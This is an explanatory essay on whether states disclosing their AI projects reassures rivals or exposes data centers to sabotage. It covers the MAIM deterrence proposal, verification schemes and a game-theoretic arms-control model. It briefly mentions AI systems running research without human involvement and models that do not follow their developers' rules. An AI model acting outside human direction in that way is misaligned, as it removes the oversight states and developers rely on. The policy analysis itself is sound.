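# AI transparency and the risk of exposing facilities to attack

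## What could be disclosed about AI projects, and why rivals might attack them

AI transparency between states means that one government tells others about the AI projects on its territory: where and how large they are, what they are training, and what the finished systems can do. The usual purpose is to reassure rivals. Governments now treat the most capable AI systems as a matter of national security, and a state that cannot see what a rival is building may assume the worst and try to stop it. But an attacker would often want the same information that a rival needs for reassurance.

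Suppose a state has twelve large data centers. Its rival can count them in satellite photographs but cannot tell which train new AI models and which only answer customers' queries. The rival's intelligence service has also picked up a rumor that one of them is building a system for military dominance. To end the rumor, the first state declares that it trains its most capable models at a single site and invites foreign inspectors there. This gives the rival reason to relax, but it also shows the rival that one site matters much more than the other eleven. If relations break down a year later, the rival will still know which site that is. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists who study arms control, call the general problem the transparency–security trade-off.

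### What a frontier AI project consists of

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Developers train them by running enormous quantities of data through specialized chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same compute.

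These assets are vulnerable in different ways. Compute is physical hardware, so a rival can damage it or cut off its power but can hardly steal a whole site. Weights are files, and a thief can copy them without altering the originals, so the owner may never notice. Methods are recorded in code and known to employees, and a single document or conversation can reveal them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds proprietary software and training data to the list. It argues that these sites differ from the telecommunications and data infrastructure that intelligence services have targeted for decades because so much value is concentrated in a single facility.

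Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*, the index page for its research on these sites). Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

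Developers concentrate computing capacity at single sites because, as Epoch AI notes, this makes it easier to train more capable models. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, which is simplest when they sit close together. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the record holder, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the period. Its successor, Colossus 2, has somewhat over a million, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a Huawei site with 81,000 has 7% as much capacity.

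An AI data center needs a very large power supply, and in some parts of the United States a grid connection takes years to secure, according to Brookings. In October 2026, after drones had hit data centers in both the Gulf and Russia that year, Connor Martin wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build.

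Epoch AI cautions that an AI data center can run many workloads in parallel or divide its capacity among several users. It counts experiments, training and the everyday running of finished models as normal uses. Rivals fear what a project's chips are computing, and an outside observer can know the site well without finding that out.

### Why a rival might attack

The best-known account of that fear is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

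The argument starts with a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. The state may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and could then gain a military advantage that other countries can never overcome. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, whatever they believe about the developer's competence or intentions. If each major power can do this to the others, none can count on achieving dominance, and the expectation of sabotage discourages them from trying.

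An attack on a rival's AI project, which they call a "maiming attack", can take milder or harsher forms, and they arrange these on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, by which a state learns what the rival project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work while the attacker's role stays hidden.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts a project openly, so that the victim knows it has suffered an attack and has to decide how to respond.
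4. Physical strikes on data centers.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers at once or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard physical strikes as a last resort and hope that the threat of milder measures will usually be enough. They also advise states to build large data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer bystanders. They think the regime would need upkeep, as nuclear deterrence did. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

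A state that relies on spies alone has to decide on partial evidence whether an AI project deserves an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of a disabling attack gives states leverage to demand better information, for example through inspections. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. If rivals could tell a destabilizing project from ordinary AI services, they would have less reason to sabotage AI facilities indiscriminately.

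It is unclear whether states would behave this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) analyzes a similar arrangement, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage," and lists what it would require. States would need clearly communicated red lines that they can monitor. An attacker would need to be both able and willing to corrupt or interrupt a rival's work. The paper questions both conditions, because governments may be too slow to develop the methods and destroying a data center would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. Security at the main projects would also have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and interfere with it.

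*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which broadly favors deterrence over racing, warns that deterrence could lead to a mistaken attack. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A state might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training the most advanced system yet at a particular data center and fire on the site, risking nuclear war. The rival could prompt that mistake by starting to hide its work.

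### What a state can disclose

A government that wants to reassure a rival can offer several kinds of information, but each is also useful to someone planning an attack or a theft.

| Type of disclosure | What it can reassure a rival about | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The known sites make up the whole program | Which places to watch, infiltrate or strike |
| Size and power | The state lacks the compute for a sudden leap, or is keeping to an agreed limit | How much capacity the loss of a site would remove |
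| Schedule | No large training run is under way in secret | When an interruption would do the most damage |
| Capability | The system cannot do what the rival fears | Who is ahead and by how much, and which weights are worth stealing |
| Training methods | The developer is not training for a prohibited purpose and is taking agreed precautions | Algorithmic secrets that a rival can copy |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a public database entry on a data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, shows what the first two rows look like in practice. It lists the owner of the chips, the two chip types the site probably uses, 170 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, and a projection that compute will rise by about three-quarters by early 2028. Readers can tell from these figures roughly what the site could do, but not what Huawei is training there now or how good the result is.

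Declaring the locations of AI facilities reassures a rival only if there is some way to check for sites left off the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections of suspect places, records from suppliers of specialized data center equipment, satellite and aerial images (including infrared), and news reports or social media posts that reveal hidden construction. It also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency's inspectors verify a facility's design information, and a similar check on a data center could confirm that it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

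Disclosing a training schedule could tell a rival when to attack. Much of the work on a large model goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that pre-training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. A schedule loses most of its value to an attacker once the run is over, while a facility's location stays useful for as long as the facility exists. Training methods are the hardest to protect once disclosed, because a rival that understands one can keep using it on its own chips.

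Disclosing capability differs from the other kinds of disclosure because its effect depends on what is revealed. A test result showing that a model is weak in the area a rival worries about will calm the rival, but an honest report of a breakthrough may alarm it and give it a reason to act soon.

Inspection can also expose things that nobody meant to disclose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who enter a data center only to certify how much compute it holds, but who may also learn about the installed hardware and its weaknesses, and about the site's security systems. The problem is worse when the site also houses other secrets or military functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes that states keep AI data centers off sensitive military installations.

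### Who receives the information

The risk of disclosure depends as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. Published information reaches everyone, including commercial competitors, third countries and armed groups that the threat of retaliation may not deter, and the publisher cannot withdraw it. But publication also lets independent researchers check the claims, and it spares governments from wondering whether two others have made a private bargain. Publishing adds the least risk when outsiders could find the facts anyway.

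Disclosing information only to a rival government keeps it from those other readers, but gives it to the state with perhaps the strongest motive and the best means to misuse it. If both governments disclose, each has some protection because it holds comparable knowledge about the other. A limited channel of this kind now exists between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement in September 2026. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing testing methods reveals much less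 than sharing the results, and neither the exchange nor the incident channel requires a list of sites or a schedule of training runs.

States would submit declarations about their AI projects to a neutral body, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors would check the declarations and tell the rival government whether the state complies, without sharing the underlying information. The rival would learn less that it could use to target facilities or copy the work, but it would have to trust a judgment it could not fully examine. The monitored state would have to trust the inspectors, who are citizens of other countries and may leak what they learn. It would also have to trust the security of the body's computers, which would hold many countries' secrets in one place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report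 only whether a project complies.

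## The case that openness makes attacks less likely

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to watch one another's AI projects, and to prepare attacks on them, whether or not anyone discloses anything. Each state will act on what it believes, even if it is wrong. If it cannot tell a project that threatens its survival from a data center used to answer customers' questions, it must either leave both alone or treat both as targets. Transparency would let it single out the project it fears and spare the rest.

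Openness can make an attack less likely even when the two governments dislike each other, because both benefit. Sabotage can use up secret network access that took the attacker years to gain, and it invites retaliation. A government that learns a site is harmless avoids both consequences, and the owner keeps the site.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, defend MAIM against its critics. They argue that poor visibility would push states to escalate early or by mistake. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had already criticized MAIM because a state with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, and say it would exist even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. They add that a country with a weak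 AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Observation also gives a worried government a reason to wait. Suppose its spies report that a foreign site is close to a breakthrough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two options: the government can wait and hope for better information, or it can attack, reasoning that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, which tempts both to move first. A government that expects to have inspectors inside the site next month can wait for their findings, while one that has only a rumor may fear that it will learn nothing more until it is too late.

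### Open Skies and remote data centers

The Open Skies Treaty appeals to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang because it let members photograph one another's territory from the air and see for themselves what was there. An AI inspection would similarly let a worried rival confirm that no destabilizing project was under way, without depending on the owner's word or on its own spies.

The analogy is weaker for AI than for missiles. A missile launcher can be recognized from the air, but a data center looks much the same whether its chips serve chatbot users or run automated research. Overflights could confirm where data centers are and roughly how large they are, but inspectors would have to examine the computing itself to rule out the use that a rival fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want inspections as well.

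"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building data centers far from cities, just as the superpowers put missile silos in thinly populated country. Deterrence under MAIM requires each state to be able to disable the other's projects, and a government may be unwilling to bomb a building in a city. A threat against a remote site is easier to believe, and carrying it out would kill fewer people. Attacking a harmless project by mistake would also do less harm, so a state that builds in remote places has more need to convince its rivals that its projects are harmless.

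### When reassurance prevents an attack

Disclosure has to lower a rival's suspicion by enough to make up for whatever it teaches the rival about hitting the site. None of these authors offers a formula for this. The one below is an invention for illustration, and so are its numbers. Suppose that a rival attacks a site whenever

s × p × L > C

Here p is the rival's estimate of the probability that the site is dangerous, and s is the chance that an attack would succeed. L is the loss the rival fears from a dangerous project, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The left side is the loss the rival expects an attack to prevent. Let L be 100 and C be 5.

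Under secrecy, the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the site is dangerous. It knows little about the layout, so it puts its chance of destroying the site at 40%. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 by 100 gives 12, which is more than 5, so the rival attacks. Now suppose that the site is harmless and the owner opens it to inspection. The rival learns exactly what to hit, which doubles its chance of success to 80%, but it now thinks there is only a 5% chance that the site is dangerous. The result falls to 4, so the rival leaves the site alone even though it has become easier to destroy.

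If the inspection only partly convinces the rival, p might fall to 0.1. The result is then 8, so the rival still attacks. The break-even value of p is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 0.0625.

| Situation | s | p | s × p × L | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, strong suspicion | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | Yes |
| Disclosure that the rival believes | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 | No |
| Disclosure that the rival half believes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
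| Secrecy, mild suspicion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | No |
| Honest disclosure of a threatening project | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72 | Yes |

Disclosure protects a site only if the rival believes it. In this example the rival has to believe it almost completely, because its suspicion must fall from 30% to about 6%. If suspicion is mild, the owner may do better to keep quiet. When p starts at 0.1, secrecy is safe, but a disclosure that fails to change the rival's mind leads to an attack.

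Governments may not yet be able to produce that degree of belief. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) identifies open technical problems in verification, which researchers would have to solve before countries could show each other that their AI systems have particular properties. It also notes that a model may not follow its developer's written rules, because training sometimes fails to produce the intended behavior. A government could therefore describe its intentions honestly and still leave a rival unsure what it had built.

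The result also depends on s and C. If disclosure taught the rival nothing new about hitting the site, s would stay at 0.4, and a fall in p to 0.1 would be enough to prevent the attack. A remote location can change C, the cost of an attack. If building in a desert cut C from 5 to 3, the rival would attack even the harmless site whose disclosure it believed, because 4 is more than 3.

Honesty is dangerous for a state whose project really does threaten its rival. In the last row of the table, it raises the expected benefit of an attack from 12 to 72. Under MAIM this is desirable, because the rival has found the project it most needs to stop. A state that foresees this may also never start such a project, but one that has already started can't be expected to disclose it.

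### What a rival infers from silence

If harmless projects disclose and threatening ones do not, a rival can treat silence as evidence of a threat. Suppose the rival knows that three of ten sites are dangerous but not which three. Without other information, it gives each site a 30% chance of being dangerous, and under the formula it attacks all ten. Seven of those sites are harmless, so this is the indiscriminate sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to avoid.

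Now suppose the owners of six harmless sites admit inspectors and convince the rival completely. Four sites stay closed, and three of those are dangerous, so the rival's estimate of the chance that any one of them is dangerous rises to 75%. With s still at 0.4, the expected benefit of attacking a closed site rises from 12 to 30. The one harmless site among them has become a more tempting target because other owners disclosed. Its owner now has a strong reason to disclose too, and if the owner does, only the dangerous projects remain hidden. Economists call this process unraveling.

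Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar inference. They think that if a state hardens its AI projects against sabotage and ignores demands for transparency, even after milder forms of pressure, others will have ample proof of its hostile intentions. This inference is too strong, because secrecy can have innocent reasons. A company may turn inspectors away to keep competitors from copying its methods, and a government may do so to protect unrelated military secrets at the site. Protection against thieves also looks much like protection against saboteurs. The more plausible these explanations are, the less a rival should conclude from secrecy, though a frightened government may not reason so carefully.

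Lying would also weaken the effect of openness. Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that a state would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress, since this might ward off sabotage while it caught up or pulled ahead. A rival that caught the state lying would give less weight to its later statements, even if they were true.

### Whether a rival can observe what matters

Critics of MAIM doubt that states could see enough of one another's AI work for deterrence to function. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable and the victim can see the missiles coming in time to respond, whereas progress toward superintelligence has no such moment. A developer may advance by many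 small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. It may also hide the work underground or spread it over many locations. Even if the work is done in the open, a rival may be unable to judge how threatening the system is. Wildeford and Delaney also think that the United States and China trust each other too little for honest statements to have much effect.

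Disclosure could help with hidden sites, but it does less for a rival that can see a system without being able to judge its capabilities. If experts disagree about whether a model would give its owner a decisive military advantage, showing the rival more of the model may not bring p close to the break-even value.

Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative to openness in which the United States would harden its projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack, and deliberately make it difficult for a rival to learn how far the work had got or where to strike. In the formula, this lowers s and raises C instead of lowering p. With s at 0.1, even a 30% suspicion gives only 3, and the rival does not attack. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination about red lines. It would also leave a decisive American victory possible, which gives a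 rival its reason to attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published another critique the same month. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, applies general deterrence theory. A red line must be one that the other side has to cross to reach the forbidden result, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. Hendrycks had offered the example of an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

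Abecassis objects that this line comes almost at the last possible moment. Some people think a recursion could run too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. The step from acceptable work, such as writing software autonomously, to a decisive weapon might also be very short. A state could draw the line earlier, around the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but a model that is better than its predecessors at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so the line would catch ordinary commercial development. A foreign government would also have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance, when even its developers cannot reliably predict them and can increase them considerably after the main training, for example by connecting the model to software that lets it act on its own.

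The same difficulties would limit how much an honest disclosure could reassure a rival. A developer could truthfully report that it was training a commercial programming model, and the rival could reasonably answer that it was worried about exactly that kind of model.

Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can only threaten to punish a violation it can detect, and he doubts it could detect such a violation without inspections. It could instead threaten ordinary AI projects, or assets that have nothing to do with AI. He expects states to resist such blackmail, and thinks any transparency won this way would need the closest scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

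Abecassis proposes moving the red line to something outsiders can watch, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centers. The size and location of a site would then be strong evidence of compliance, and a rival would have less need to know what the chips were computing. But this line would no longer separate destabilizing projects from ordinary services, because a commercial data center could cross it simply by being large. Abecassis also accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

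The size of a state's AI infrastructure can also be a poor guide to its progress. In an AI Frontiers essay, Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They could just as easily miss a new algorithm that gets far more from the same hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with R1, a model that had needed considerably less money and infrastructure than American frontier models. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. A state could therefore be open about every building it owns without reducing its rival's main uncertainty, which is how far the state's AI has advanced.

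### Replies from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI projects are hard to hide. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to obtain their internal information.

States might therefore escape the circularity that Abecassis describes by starting with the spying and hacking they already do, making threats based on what they find, and bargaining for inspections later. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would quickly accept verification without such pressure.

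They say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If those projections are wrong, they argue, the same inspection arrangements could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, has since warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in 2026. If forthcoming models can do this, states have little time left to agree on how to detect a recursion.

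Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends protecting American AI from theft and sabotage with a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not influence anyone's behavior. They expect governments to clarify the limits through continuing talks and, where talks fail, through early and mild acts of sabotage.

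A vague limit can deter a government, which may hold back because it does not know where its rival's limit lies. But a developer that wants to show it is within the limit needs to know what the limit is to decide what to disclose. If the limit is an intelligence recursion, the developer has to show that people still direct its research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies do today, and neither satellite images nor power consumption would reveal the difference. Inspectors would need to see how the developer works, which could include the methods it would least like a rival to copy.

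A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would succeed make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. Neither seemed a problem to the commenter while security was terrible and there were few frontier data centers, but states would eventually have to address both. This defense gets weaker as AI companies improve their security, because rivals would then depend on deliberate disclosure to learn what their spies can now find out.

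## The case that openness gives rivals better targets

In the example above, a rival left a site alone once it was convinced the site was harmless, even though the inspection had shown it how to destroy the site. This reasoning assumes that the rival's only reason to attack is fear of the site. States also quarrel over territory, trade and influence, and a government that has learned how to disable another country's data centers can use that knowledge in any of these disputes.

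In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers from RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces, even if the war had not started over AI. To make such attacks look unpromising, he writes, a state can intercept the attackers, conceal or disguise its sites, harden them, or spread the work so that no single loss would cripple it. Openness gives up concealment and can also reveal where the hardening is incomplete, which lets an attacker choose the weakest point. Mueller therefore expects transparency to reduce rivals' suspicion and hostility but also to increase their ability to attack.

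In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) worked out when this increase is large enough to rule out an agreement. They tested their answer on Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the arms talks between the world wars and several Cold War negotiations. Their model was designed for weapons, but it also applies to AI if "arming" means secretly building a system that the two sides agreed not to build.

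### The bargain between two states

State A, the monitoring state, worries that state B will arm. The two are also in dispute over something that they can divide between them, and they bargain over it again in every period. A period runs as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the disputed good for that period.
2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
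3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail, in which case B can try again later.
4. If B tried and failed, A may receive a signal of the attempt at the start of the next period. If B succeeded, both sides know at once.

The costly action can be an invasion, a limited strike, covert intervention, sanctions or an arms buildup to match B's. For AI, examples would include bombing a data center or rushing to build a bigger one.

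When B is closed, A has to rely on its own spies, intercepted communications and satellite images. Openness adds inspections, overflights and B's own reports, so A is more likely to detect an attempt to arm. A may miss an attempt but never receives a false alarm.

Openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and harm B's, and it never does the reverse. Coe and Vaynman give several reasons. Inspectors may include spies who recruit informants or collect targeting information, aircraft may photograph weaknesses in B's other forces, and a declaration about one thing may let A work out something B did not declare.

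Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict, and A would then offer B less or attack. B is not trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm. A government can therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out of its data centers even if everyone knows what it is building there.

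### The two requirements

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers B a better share in return. Both can gain, because the deal saves the resources that B's arming and A's response would use up. But each has to prefer keeping the deal to breaking it, which leads to two requirements.

A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would rather comply. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum level of monitoring. Monitoring also must not improve A's military position so much that A would rather attack than honor the deal. This is the security requirement, and it sets a maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, any level of monitoring between them will support a deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, any monitoring that satisfies A exposes B too much.

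Three corollaries follow.

- **Corollary 1:** the two sides can make a deal without any cooperation on monitoring if, and only if, A's own intelligence is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat.
- **Corollary 2:** if openness has no effect on how a conflict would go, the two sides will always make a deal, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.
- **Corollary 3:** if A's own intelligence is not good enough, a deal that opens B to monitoring is possible if, and only if, the trade-off between transparency and security is not too severe.

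Surprisingly, Corollary 2 holds even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so trying one would leave A no worse off. On this account, the obstacle to an agreement is what A learns about how to hurt B while checking for cheating. Distrust and fear of a sudden breakthrough would not prevent one on their own.

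### The conditions in symbols

Proposition 3 in the article states the conditions for an open deal as two inequalities. The notation here is slightly simpler than the original.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain next period is worth today, as a fraction of the same gain now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
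| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be worked out |
| A(closed), B(closed) | What each side expects from a conflict while B is closed | 5.5 and 3.5 |
| A(open), B(open) | What each side expects from a conflict while B is open | Varies |
| A(armed), B(armed) | What each side expects from a conflict once B has armed | 1 and 8 |
| A(no deal), B(no deal) | What each side expects if they never make a deal | 5.5 and 3.5 |
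| A(caught), B(caught) | What each side expects after A catches B cheating | Varies |
| S | What a deal saves, compared with what both sides get after A catches B | 1 |

The disputed good is worth 1 in each period, so its total value over time is 1 ÷ (1 − δ), which is 10 in the example. S is this total minus A(caught) and B(caught). When A catches B cheating, A either attacks while B is still open or goes back to the situation without a deal, whichever is better for A.

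The transparency condition is:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × [B(armed) − B(caught)] − k

The left side is the most B can lose by cheating. It equals the savings from the deal multiplied by the chance that B's cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees it or because it fails and A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost of trying.

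The security condition is:

1 + δ × A(open) − k + δ × [λ × B(armed) + (1 − λ) × B(no deal)] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side adds up the value of the current period, what A could get by attacking while B is open, and what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and then arming. If the sum is more than the total available, no way of dividing the disputed good will keep both A and B in the deal.

### A worked example

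The numbers in the table are invented. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, which would make λ and k smaller than these, but larger values make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict. If A tolerated B's arming, B could expect at least 4.79 from repeated attempts, and A would not accept less than the 5.5 it can get by fighting. Together they would need about 10.29, but only 9.64 is left once B has used up resources on its attempts. A therefore fights, which leaves A with 5.5 and B with 3.5. The conflict destroys the remaining 1, which a deal could save.

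If B stays closed, the right side of the transparency condition is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3.5) − 0.1, or 0.71. The left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so τ has to be at least about 0.74. The two sides can therefore make a deal without inspectors only if A's spies and satellites would catch at least about three in four attempts. At a detection rate of one half, B would have to open up for a deal.

The security condition then limits how much A can gain from B's openness. By shutting out the inspectors and arming, B could secure the equivalent of about 4.29. That leaves 5.71 of the total for A, so A(open) can't be higher.

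If inspections change the conflict values from 5.5 and 3.5 to 5.6 and 3.4, A needs 5.6 to stay in the deal and B needs 4.29. The sum is 9.89, so both can have enough. The detection rate must now be about 0.76, slightly higher than before, because A needs a slightly larger share and has less left to reward B for complying.

If inspections are more revealing and change the values to 6.0 and 3.0, A needs 6.0. Adding B's 4.29 gives 10.29, more than there is to divide. The two end up in conflict, although a deal would have left both better off. Better detection alone can't make the deal work, because τ does not appear in the security condition.

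A's prospects can improve by only about 0.21 before the deal fails. That limit looks very tight, but it depends heavily on how much each side would lose in a conflict. If each side lost another half unit by fighting while B is closed, the closed values would be 5 and 3. A deal without inspectors would then need a detection rate of only 0.31, and openness could improve A's prospects by as much as 1.11.

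Two nuclear powers can therefore safely show each other a good deal if they expect any attack to lead to war, but much less if they expect to get away with covert sabotage. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI would require very little investment, and that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. Disclosure is least safe against the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, which its proponents hope will usually be enough.

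### How severe the trade-off is for AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the severity of the trade-off to depend on what the agreement limits and which state has to open up. Inspectors must look harder to have the same chance of catching a cheat if a capability is small, can be produced quickly or at many sites, or resembles something permitted. Each visit also reveals more when more of the state's other secrets are near the places inspected.

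They compare two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, would involve inspecting reactors and processing plants, which are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into weapons would be much harder to check, because a state could do the work quickly at any of many military bases and pass it off as conventional explosives tests.

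AI has a version of both. Building a frontier data center resembles producing fissile material, since it takes years and is hard to hide. Using the finished site for a prohibited purpose is more like making the weapon, since the owner needs no new building and can start as soon as the software is ready. The owner also has many sites to choose from, because more than half of the world's AI compute lies outside the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. An agreement that limits how many large sites a state may have could rely mostly on satellites, while one that restricts what the chips compute would require much more intrusive inspections of each site.

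Because military AI work resembles civilian work, a commercial training run could also easily raise a false alarm, and B would then have to reveal still more to clear itself. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this out because they assume that A never receives a false alarm.

Colocation varies from site to site. Private companies own many of the largest American data centers, which should make inspection less dangerous than it would be at a military base. But the same companies work for the security services. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe mention Anthropic's November 2024 announcement that it had deployed a Claude model in a Top Secret environment to help the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons evaluate the model's risks. This does not show that classified work shares a building with commercial training, but a government would have to rule that out before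 letting foreign inspectors in.

How much inspections reveal also depends on the type of state. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites would learn little that was not already public. If the government conceals much of its affairs and the military runs the sites, however, inspections might reveal the condition of the economy, corruption, or dissent within the armed forces. The same inspection rules can therefore harm one party to an agreement much more than the other.

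### Why dual-use technology is hard to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how these problems vary between technologies. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. The paper proposes two measures for comparing technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses are developed separately, how states deploy it, and how quickly an owner can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others.

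In one example, inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it is not making armed drones. They also learn how the country could produce military drones in general. A rival could add the factory to its target list for a future war, use the information for sabotage in peacetime, or pass on details of the power systems to its own manufacturers.

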